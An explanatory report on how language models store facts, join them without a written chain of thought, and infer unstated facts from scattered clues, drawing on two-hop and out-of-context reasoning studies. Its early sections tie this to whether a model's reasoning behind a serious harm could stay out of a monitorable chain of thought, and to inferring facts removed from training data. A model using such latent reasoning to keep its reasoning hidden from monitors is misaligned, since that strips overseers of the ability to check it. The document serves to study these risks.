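# How language models combine public knowledge into new abilities, and what this means for judging their dangers

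## What a language model learns from public text, and what "emergent" means

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The program writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models with further training.

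Language models learn mostly from public text, but they can sometimes answer questions that no public document answers. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in Taylor Swift's birth year. A model can answer "Camilo José Cela" at once, without writing out any steps, although probably no page in its training data connects Swift to Cela. Presumably it learned her birth year from some documents and the prizewinner from others, and combined the two facts. (Evans acknowledges that one often can't be sure a model hasn't memorised the answer.) Combining facts this way is harmless when they concern a pop star, but facts about pathogens and private people are also scattered across public documents.

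### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The developer gathers a very large collection of text, most of it public, and the model predicts each token in it from the ones before. The training algorithm compares each prediction with the token that follows. The pretraining loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits. The loss for a text of n tokens is the average, L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens).

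Few developers publish what their training data contains, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, breaks down the model's 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data by source. Ordinary web pages make up 76 percent, academic PDFs 13.6 percent, computer code 6.9 percent and Wikipedia 0.04 percent. The academic PDFs alone number 84 million, so a model like this takes in a large amount of specialist science.

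Companies with commercial models disclose far less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives the size of the text collection only as "more than 10 trillion" tokens. It lists the sources only by broad type: Common Crawl (a nonprofit's archive of the web), specialised datasets from sharing platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, pages from the company's own crawler, licensed and private datasets, some users' chats, machine-written text and physical texts. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that even developers who let anyone download a model's weights often don't release the training data. Outsiders therefore usually can't check whether a given fact was in the training data, which weakens any claim that a model worked the fact out itself.

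Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, as Anthropic describes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Researchers also use it to put a few invented facts into a model and see what the model can do with them.

### How weights hold facts

Everything a model retains from training is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine how the program turns input text into predictions. The weights start out random. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm shifts them slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more likely. Programmers don't type in facts such as "apples grow on trees", an example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Each document slightly changes many weights,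 which many other documents also change. A fact ends up as a pattern across many weights, and those weights help store other facts too.

A model can store only a limited amount of what it reads. Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of simple facts, such as the capital of a country, and found that they store about 2 bits of such knowledge per weight. On that estimate, a model with 7 billion weights has room for more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead measured how much random data a model can hold, and found about 3.6 bits per weight. Even at the higher figure, the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 would have room for only about 115 billion bits. It trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which leaves about a fiftieth of a bit per token, far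 too little to keep the text. Morris and colleagues observed that models memorise until they are full, then memorise less of each text and begin to generalise.

Which facts survive depends on the size of the model and on how often the facts come up. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad ones to obscure ones, and checked automatically whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, all of known size and similar design, one formula accounted for 60 percent of the variation:

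quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the training data mention it), and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Smith and colleagues fitted the constants α, β and γ to the data. They propose that facts overlap inside the model and interfere with each other. In their account, frequent mention strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has more room to keep facts apart, which lowers the noise. They acknowledge that other explanations could fit the same data. If theirs is right, a larger model may be able to recall a fact whose signal is too weak for a small model trained on the same text.

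### Layers and attention

The weights are arranged in a stack of layers, and text passes through the stack in order. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer revises in two steps. First, attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions, so that in "Michael Jordan" the position of "Jordan" picks up "Michael". Then a feed-forward network works on each position separately, and most stored facts seem to enter at this step. The combination "Michael Jordan" activates weights that add "plays basketball" to the list. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives this example, which is deliberately idealised. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token, so each pass through the stack yields one token.

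Ordinary trained models are messier than this, and they seem to have no single place from which one could cut a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked at how two models with 8 billion weights complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In some layers they overwrote the model's internal state for "Angela Merkel" with its state for "Bill Gates". They then searched for the smallest set of layers that had to process Merkel's name for the model to still answer "German". Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one backup route through other layers. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, edited facts by swapping out a whole feed-forward network, but that was a proof of concept with networks they had constructed for the purpose.

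### From the weights, in context, or through a chain of thought

Given only a question, a model can recall a fact from its weights, or it can find the fact in its context, the text it is currently processing, such as a pasted article or a search result. It can also write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a chain of thought. Any facts it recalls while doing so become part of the context.

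The Nobel question works with or without a chain of thought. If the model can write first, it can note that Swift was born in 1989, then that Cela won in 1989, then give the answer. Each step is an easy recall, and the written year is available for the next one. If the model has to answer immediately, it must use latent reasoning, combining the facts inside its layers without writing out intermediate steps. CSET notes that asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics with no further training, so a test that leaves this out will understate what the model can do.

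A model can fail to recall a fact that is stored in its weights, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, an earlier open model whose training data anyone can search. On facts about things that appear exactly once in the data, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 84 percent, while the model's own answers scored 54 percent. The gap shrank in larger models.

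### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

Pretraining loss falls so regularly as developers add weights, data and computing power that they can forecast a large model's loss from those of small ones. Individual abilities do not necessarily improve as regularly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes the standard example, three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

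A model can gain an ability without a visible change in its loss curve, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 bits to zero. Its average loss drops by only 0.000005 bits, too little to notice on the curve, even though the model has learned to add. A model can also improve for a long time before its test scores move. The *Olmo 3* report observes that small models score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice tests, so its developers instead track how much probability a small model gives to the correct answer. That probability starts rising earlier. People disagree about how far the famous jumps come from the way the tests are scored.

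### Three meanings of "emergent"

People call many of these abilities emergent, and they mean different things by it.

One meaning of "emergent" is that nobody trained the model for the ability. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which could multiply two-digit numbers without explicit training. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, distinguish two readings of "not trained for". The first is that the developers may not have known what was in their data. ChatGPT's plausible chess moves, for example, are unsurprising given how many chess games are on the web. The second is that the data may have held nothing that could have taught the ability, which someone would have to search the data to establish. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no study that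 had done such a search.

"Emergent" can also describe something that appears suddenly as a system grows. A road can take more and more cars without trouble until a few extra ones bring traffic to a halt. Researchers who study language models usually use the word in this sense. A 2022 paper by researchers mostly at Google defined an "emergent ability" as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

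The oldest meaning comes from the study of complex systems, where a whole can have properties that its parts lack, as water is wet though a single water molecule isn't. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, treats this novelty as the defining feature, and adds that nobody has shown suddenness or unpredictability to be either necessary or sufficient for it. Applied loosely to language models, this meaning covers every ability they acquire, because, as CSET observes, people design only a network's basic structure and its training algorithm. Krakauer and colleagues want a much stricter test, under which an ability is emergent only if the network has formed some compact internal description that produces it. A jump in scores or a researcher's surprise isn't enough. For questions about knowledge, a narrower version of the oldest meaning is enough, in which a model produces a fact that no training document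 states by combining things that the documents do state. The answer about Cela looks like an example.

An ability can be emergent in one of these senses and not in another. GPT-3's ability to multiply was untrained, and it also appeared only above a certain size. OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal picture of the board without being trained to do so, but this involved no increase in scale. (Krakauer and colleagues add that the picture may be a large collection of rules of thumb, in which case it would fail their stricter test.) A developer who trains ever larger models on arithmetic could also see a sudden jump in the very skill being trained. This matters for safety because a model's capacity to combine facts could grow gradually, without a jump that would alert anyone, and a jump on some test may involve no new combination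 at all.

### A missing fact and the hints around it

A developer who worries about a dangerous fact can remove the documents that state it before training begins. Models do answer less accurately when the facts are missing from their training data. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion weights, correctly answered 80 to 83 percent of multiple-choice questions about material in its training data, but only about 44 percent of questions about events after its release. Part of that gap comes from how the questions were selected, since Ye and colleagues had discarded every question about later events that any of three model sizes got right even once in eleven open-ended tries. More importantly, those events had not yet happened when the model was trained, so the data could contain few hints of them.

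When the paper reporting a scientific result is removed from the training data, by contrast, related material remains, including the earlier papers that led up to it, textbook chapters on the method and reports of similar results. Models can sometimes use such material to infer what is missing. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model fine-tuned only on a city's distances from other cities can name the city. Whether a model can infer a dangerous fact from hints in its training data may well depend on whether it has only its weights to go on, or can also write out its reasoning and search for more information.

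## Joining two stored facts without writing out the steps

To answer the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question. If r₁ means "the performer of" and r₂ means "the spouse of", the answer is r₂(r₁(*Imagine*)), and the bridge entity is r₁(*Imagine*).

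With a chain of thought, a model can look up each fact in a separate pass through its layers, but latent reasoning has to fit both lookups into one pass. Two-hop questions therefore test whether a model can internally combine facts it learned from separate documents. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) argued in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if models can't answer such questions without writing out the steps, the longer reasoning behind a serious harm may also have to appear in the chain of thought, where people could monitor it.

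### Two lookups in one pass

In the simplest account, the earlier layers make the first hop. At the position of "Imagine", attention gathers the words "performer of", and a feed-forward network adds "John Lennon" to the list of numbers there. The later layers make the second hop, in which attention carries "John Lennon" to the end of the question and another feed-forward network adds "Yoko Ono".

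This works only if the first fact is stored in an earlier layer than the second, because text passes through the layers once, from first to last. Suppose the fact about the song is in layer 20 and the fact about the marriage is in layer 10. By the time the model has identified Lennon, it has already passed the layer that could have supplied his spouse.

If training scattered facts evenly over the layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. (With L layers, the exact figure is ½(1 − 1/L), or 48 percent for 32 layers, because the two facts sometimes land in the same layer.) Balesni and colleagues treat 50 percent as a minimum, since a model may hold a fact in more than one place. For example, if each fact had two copies at random depths, the lookup would fail only when both copies of the first fact were in later layers than both copies of the second,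 which happens one time in six. Hochman and colleagues' finding that most facts have a backup route also supports treating 50 percent as a minimum. So if storage order were a model's only handicap, it should get at least half of the two-hop questions right when it knows both facts.

### How shortcuts inflate the scores

Models can do about that well on questions about the real world. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on a public collection of multi-hop questions. By their counts, the model knew both facts behind 1,029 two-hop questions and answered 609 of them (59 percent) correctly.

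A score like this probably overstates how often models join facts. Many web pages mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, so a model can learn to link the two without going through Lennon. Some pages may answer the whole question. A model can also ignore the first half of a question and guess an answer that is common for the second half. Liu and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the first fact.

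Balesni and colleagues concluded from earlier work that memorised answers account for most, though not all, of the success on real facts. They add that pretraining collections are too large for anyone to reliably filter out every document that reveals an answer. Real joining and shortcuts can also coexist. Researchers who traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found circuits for both.

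A partial remedy is to ask about facts that rarely appear in the same document. Few documents connect Scarlett Johansson's birth year with the country that hosted that year's Summer Olympics, and the question about Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize works the same way. But a document connecting the facts could still exist.

### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues made up the facts so that no pretraining document could contain the answers. They generated 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

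They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct (a similar model from Alibaba), and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The training data contained the two facts of every triplet separately. For 450 triplets, it also included the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once directly, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. They tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 triplets. With 30 rewordings of each item, the training set had 68,580 question-answer pairs.

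All four models did well on the held-out questions when they could write out a chain of thought, though GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. When they had to answer directly, all four scored at chance, although they recalled the single facts almost perfectly. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers, which can reveal a slight preference for the right city that a count of correct answers could miss. The loss was about as high as on answers shuffled at random among the questions, so the models showed no such preference.

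Storage order can't fully explain this failure, because if the order were random, the model could still have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues still tried to force the right order. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first facts, then only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, then all the layers on two-hop questions, and repeated the cycle. The loss on held-out questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

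They also tried pushing the model to produce the bridge entity. They added a second term to the training loss:

L = L_text + c · L_bridge

L_text is the ordinary loss on the text. L_bridge measures how badly the model's internal state, at layer 10 and the last token of the phrase describing the bridge entity, represents that entity, and c sets the weight of L_bridge. The model learned to produce the right bridge entities for the training questions but not for the held-out ones, and its two-hop score didn't improve. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term rewards only the first hop, not the use of the bridge entity for a second lookup.

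### When one of the facts is real

Llama 3 8B did answer some two-hop questions directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach the model to link the two without going through Hay. The model also had some success without any fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts among those of ten other triplets. Attention can then reach both facts in the text, and the model doesn't have to recall either from its weights. (Even this takes a lot of training. In November 2026 Allen-Zhu reported that models with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training scored about 50 percent at best on a very simple question of this kind, where guessing gives 33 percent.)

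A more telling experiment tested whether a model could join an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small sets of facts about fictional people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one set at a time. They then asked two-hop questions, which require both an invented fact and a real one, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly.

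Twenty percent is low partly because the model sometimes didn't know the second fact. It joined about a third of the pairs for which it knew both. No web page mentions Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's taste in programming languages, so the model can't have memorised the answer. A model that learns a new fact can therefore sometimes connect it at once to what it learned in pretraining, without writing out the steps.

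Balesni and colleagues were surprised that models could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. They did not explain the difference, but they offered a guess about the failures. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay teaches a model to output "Hay", while learning that Hay was born in Showing teaches it to recognise "Hay" as an input. The internal form the model uses to produce a name may be useless for looking up facts stored under that name.

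### Facts a model has met only on their own

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found this kind of mismatch in a model small enough to study in detail. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 single facts made of symbols, which covered 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to other entities. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop questions, built from only 38,000 of those facts. The model therefore practised joining most facts but saw the remaining 2,000 only in isolation.

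The researchers tested the model on four kinds of new two-hop questions, depending on whether the first and second facts were each practised or isolated. They later ran the same tests on a looped version of the model, which sends text through the same layers twice.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect, after long training | 100% |
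| isolated | practised | improves later still | 97% |
| practised | isolated | near chance | 97% |
| isolated | isolated | near chance | 84% |

In the standard model everything depends on the second fact. An isolated fact can start a chain but can't finish one.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues examined the model's internal state layer by layer. By layer 5, the model had identified the bridge entity. Late in training, it still gave the right answer when they replaced its representation of that entity with the same entity's representation from a different fact. It had learned to represent each entity the same way across facts, which explains why the first fact doesn't need practice.

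To finish a two-hop question, the upper layers must apply the second relation to the bridge entity, but training on a single fact doesn't teach them to do this. If the model is trained only on "Hay's birth city", its lower layers already arrive at "Showing", and its upper layers merely convert that into an output. Zhang and colleagues checked this by trying to predict the final layer's state from the state at layer 5 with one linear formula. The formula was almost perfect for single facts but did much worse for two-hop questions, as one would expect if the upper layers still had to apply the second relation. An isolated fact is thus available only in the lower layers, and the bridge entity emerges too late to use it, which is another form of the earlier problem with storage order.

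This could also explain the results of Balesni and colleagues. Their held-out facts had appeared only on their own, like the isolated facts in the small model. The fact about Scala's creator, by contrast, probably appeared in many different combinations during pretraining, so it could serve as a second hop. This explanation fits the results well, but a small model trained on symbols is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

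Zhang and colleagues found two ways to repair the failure. The first was to train the upper layers further on the isolated facts, fed in as internal states instead of symbols, which helped a great deal but added a training stage. The second was the loop, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that on the second pass the layers that store the isolated fact process the bridge entity. This requires the entity's internal form after the first pass to resemble its form when it enters as a symbol. In the standard model the two forms were unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In the looped model it was 0.81. The benefit was smaller on sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, where the looped model scored 79 percent when only the second fact was isolated and 66 percent when both were.

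### Longer chains

So far, we have described models as finding the bridge entity first and the answer after it. Liu and colleagues tested whether real models work this way on questions of up to four hops. They took the internal state from one layer, inserted it into a second prompt designed to elicit a description, and noted which entity the model described. This shows roughly how early each entity in a chain becomes readable.

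The bridge entity did come first on two-hop questions, but this order did not hold on four-hop questions. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the end of the question by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the position of the question's subject only at layer 5.6. A model that worked strictly step by step couldn't have the answer before the bridge entities it depends on. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and found it more often in longer chains.

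They suggest that the early layers recall many things at once, including likely answers prompted by the question's wording, and that attention in later layers then selects one. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, disturbing this early recall near the end of the question harmed the answers more than disturbing the subject did, but in Llama 3 the subject mattered more. When a question requires a long chain of facts, a weak model may therefore rely more on answers that the wording makes likely, which would also help explain why shortcuts are so common.

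This is still a hypothesis, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An entity can be readable in a model's internal state without affecting the answer, and the four-hop averages come from 275 correctly answered questions for Llama 3 and only 42 for GPT-J. The simple two-step account still fits two-hop questions but describes longer ones poorly.

Longer chains are also much harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The number of layers a model needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data it needed grew exponentially.

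### What leading models can do

Large models have nevertheless improved quickly at this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that chain unrelated real facts, mostly through numbers, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Greenblatt designed the questions so that a model was unlikely to have memorised the answers and would score below 5 percent by always guessing the most common one.

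GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 60 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On three-hop questions, the scores were 3.9, 7 and 34 percent. Missing facts weren't the obstacle, since Claude Opus 4.5, a close relative of Opus 4, recalled 99.7 percent of them and answered 96.8 percent of the chained questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning.

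The higher scores depend partly on a count from 1 to 300 that Greenblatt added after each question. The numbers carry no information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60 to 46 percent on two-hop questions and from 34 to 18 percent on three-hop ones. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly, and put the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its scores at a bit under 10 percent. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. Opus 4 rose from 31 to 52 percent on a subset of better-known facts.

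Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. This drop is sharper than expected if each extra hop carried the same risk of error. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers 60 percent of two-hop questions, which require one join. If it made each further join at the same rate, it would answer 36 percent of three-hop questions, close to its actual 34 percent, and 22 percent of four-hop questions. The models may have too few layers to complete four hops, but the longer questions also draw on a different mix of facts, which could explain some of the drop.

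Another of Greenblatt's tests supports the idea that depth is the problem. Opus 4.5 was right 86 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent when asked to recall and add two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. A model can look up both numbers in parallel. When the question went on to ask which element has that sum as its atomic number, the scores dropped to 7 and 36 percent.

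*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, September 2026) reports the newest measurement, which compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 handwritten prompts. One question starts with Albert Einstein's birth city. The model has to find the longest river through that city, the last national capital downstream, the inventor that capital's airport is named after, and the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Subramani then gave the models more and more of the chain.

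| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm (the city) | 62% | 4% |
| the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can handle four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, Astra may have skipped some steps, and different puzzles could have given a different gap. But Subramani ran each prompt at least 20 times, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning on any run.

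One possible reason for the jump is that Astra loops. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (2026), thinks this design is highly likely, though OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says OpenAI researchers responded to the reports by saying the company had limited its use of looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

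Subramani suspects that even a modest loop helps a lot, because it gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. This is how the loop helped in Zhang and colleagues' small model. Raschka attributes Astra's general performance mostly to better training methods and data, but also describes experiments in which looping improved multi-step mathematics and barely changed how much information the model stored. On that evidence, a loop would help a model join the facts it already has but not store more. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently test which explanation is right for Astra.

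These trivia questions deliberately connect unrelated facts. Facts about a single technical subject often appear together in a textbook or review article, and Balesni and colleagues found that models join facts more easily when they share a document. Trivia scores may therefore underestimate what a model can work out within one specialist field without writing out the steps.

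## Inferring a fact that no document states

To answer a two-hop question, a model only has to join two facts, each stated in some document. A model can also learn a fact that no document states, by combining small clues from thousands of documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in simple cases in *Connecting the Dots* and called it inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model draws its conclusion from many observations, and out-of-context because those observations were in its training data, not in its prompt.

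### The definition

The definition starts from a hidden value z, such as the identity of a city. Researchers generate training documents by a process φ_T that depends on z, and test questions by a different process φ_E that also depends on z:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)  and  q ~ φ_E(z)

The researchers fine-tune a model on the documents and then ask it the questions, with no documents in the prompt and no chain of thought. The questions must differ in form from the documents, so that the model can't answer by continuing a familiar pattern and should do well only if it has learned z. The questions also require knowledge from pretraining. For example, a model that has worked out that a code name stands for Paris still needs to know what people eat in France.

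### Naming a city from its distances

Suppose "City 50337" is 6,000 km from Toronto and 6,500 km from Nairobi. It then lies at one of the two points where circles of those radii around Toronto and Nairobi cross, either Paris or a point in the Atlantic off Western Sahara. Its distance from Delhi would show which, since Delhi is about 6,600 km from Paris and 9,200 km from the point in the ocean.

In the actual experiment, Treutlein and colleagues added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result, which stopped the model from matching the numbers to distances it had memorised. Each distance therefore narrowed the city's location only to a broad band, so three distances weren't enough and the model had to combine many. Other training examples gave a compass direction, for instance that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa.

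The researchers gave code names to five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They compared each one with 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, because nearby cities would have made the task too easy. For each pair, they stated the distance and the direction in five wordings each. With a few comparisons among the five cities themselves, this made 5,045 examples per code-named city and 25,225 in all. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the early days of ChatGPT, each with its own set of code names.

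The models learned the training task fairly well. Their estimates of the distance to new faraway cities were off by 283 km on average. They did worse on cities within 2,000 km, probably because the training data included few short distances.

When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time. They were also better than a model without the fine-tuning at picking out the right country from among its neighbours, and the right city from among others in the same country. On multiple-choice questions about local food, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct dish an average probability of 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing among the five options.

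The food is a two-hop question. The model had to infer the first fact, but the second, what people eat in France, is common in pretraining data. This fits the earlier finding by Balesni and colleagues that a model can sometimes combine a newly learned fact with a well-known one.

The task was easier because the prompt said that each code name stood for a real city, which narrowed the possible answers, and because the cities were famous. When the code name stood for Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities, because a strong expectation from pretraining outweighed the evidence. Models would probably have more trouble inferring an obscure technical fact, as they did with Ankara, than a city as famous as Paris.

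### Coins, functions and parities

Four other tasks tested whether the ability extends beyond geography.

| Task | Hidden value | One training example | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | how often a coin lands heads | the outcome of one flip | detects the direction of the bias, rarely its size |
| Functions | a rule such as "divide by 3 and round down" | input 19 gives output 6 | can write out most of the simple rules |
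| Mixture of functions | a pair of rules, such as x − 1 and 3x | three inputs and their outputs under one of the two rules | poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | eight variables, each 0 or 1 | whether a sum of four to six of them is odd | 80 percent probability on the right values |

The coin experiment shows how much evidence models can combine in training. A single flip reveals almost nothing about a coin's bias, and even an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to tell with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Asked to choose between the two figures, every model preferred 80 percent. But the models trained on the 80 percent coin preferred it more strongly, so the researchers could tell from the answers which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4. The models also exaggerated the bias. After training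 on a coin that landed on one side 80 percent of the time, they predicted that side more than 90 percent of the time.

In the parity task, most single examples reveal nothing about any one variable. If A + B + C + D is odd, A can still be either 0 or 1. The model can only find A by combining several sums, much like solving simultaneous equations.

The functions task had 19 rules, each with a random six-letter name. The fine-tuned models could often write a rule as a line of computer code, and could also find an input that gives a certain output. This worked even for rules with arbitrary large numbers, such as x + 883, which are unlikely to be common in pretraining data. But the models defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time and x + 5 almost never, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. Treutlein and colleagues offer several possible reasons for such uneven results, including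 noise, but don't know which is right.

In all of these tasks except the mixture, the model could store what it had learned under a name. The mixture task had no names, because real documents that hint at a missing fact don't label it. The models did worst on this task, but they still picked the right pair of rules more often than the baseline.

### Memory, prompts and model size

A model might give the right answer without having learned anything, because "Paris" is a likely answer to any question about a mystery city. To control for this, the researchers measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different code name, or how often an untrained model chose that answer from a list.

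The model probably infers the hidden value during fine-tuning, rather than memorising the training examples and working out the value only when asked. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, and didn't let it write out its reasoning. It essentially failed on cities, coins and parity, and did somewhat better on the two function tasks. If a model can't infer the city from examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so from examples it must first recall.

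The comparison was uneven, since fine-tuning used about 5,000 examples per city. But increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, also did worse with examples in the prompt than fine-tuned models did. The researchers chose tasks they expected to suit fine-tuning, and they did not test whether a chain of thought would close the gap.

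GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. On coins, mixtures and parity, it was no better at the training task, so it must have been better at using what it had learned. Larger models may therefore be better at using what they learn, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the two models differ. On the parity task, the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights was better than the one with 70 billion at stating a variable's value, but worse at some of the other questions.

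These results were a clear advance on early language models, which could not reliably infer "robins can fly" from "a robin is a bird", according to a survey cited in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026). But they came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The later studies described below are mostly about how the inference works and where it goes wrong. One of them used GPT-4o, and the others used open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights. They don't show how well a leading model of 2026 would do on the original tasks. The best scores on two-hop questions have risen about sixfold since GPT-4, so the 2024 results are best read as a minimum.

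### Is it reasoning, or finding a concept?

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what this kind of fine-tuning changes inside a model. They kept the original weights of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, fixed and trained a small set of extra weights in a single layer. At each token, the extra weights add a list of numbers to the model's internal state. These lists lay along nearly the same line for every token, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, although the method allows a different list for each token.

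The trained extra weights thus mostly added one fixed list of numbers, known as a steering vector. Wang and colleagues then trained a single vector instead of the extra weights. For the city and function tasks, they added it only where the code name appeared. The model did at least as well on the test questions as it had with the extra weights.

They suggest that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, which it uses whenever it answers a question about Tokyo. Predicting distances from "City 12345" becomes easier if the code name activates that representation, so training pushes the model in that direction. The model can then also answer questions about the city's country, with no further learning. In another of their tasks, the model learned to choose the safer of two options without any label saying which was safer. The words closest to the resulting vector included "cautious",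 "lowering", words for "reduce" in several languages, and the apparently unrelated "clarinet".

The evidence has gaps. When Wang and colleagues trained extra weights in every layer, the model could hardly answer the test questions about cities and functions. The learned vector also didn't resemble the difference between the model's internal states for the real name and for the code name, although one would expect it to if training simply steered the code name towards an existing concept. Each new training run produced a rather different vector. Both methods failed in a task where the model had to report a hidden trigger for its own behaviour, so that task can't show whether a vector would have been enough. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-3.5 worked the same way.

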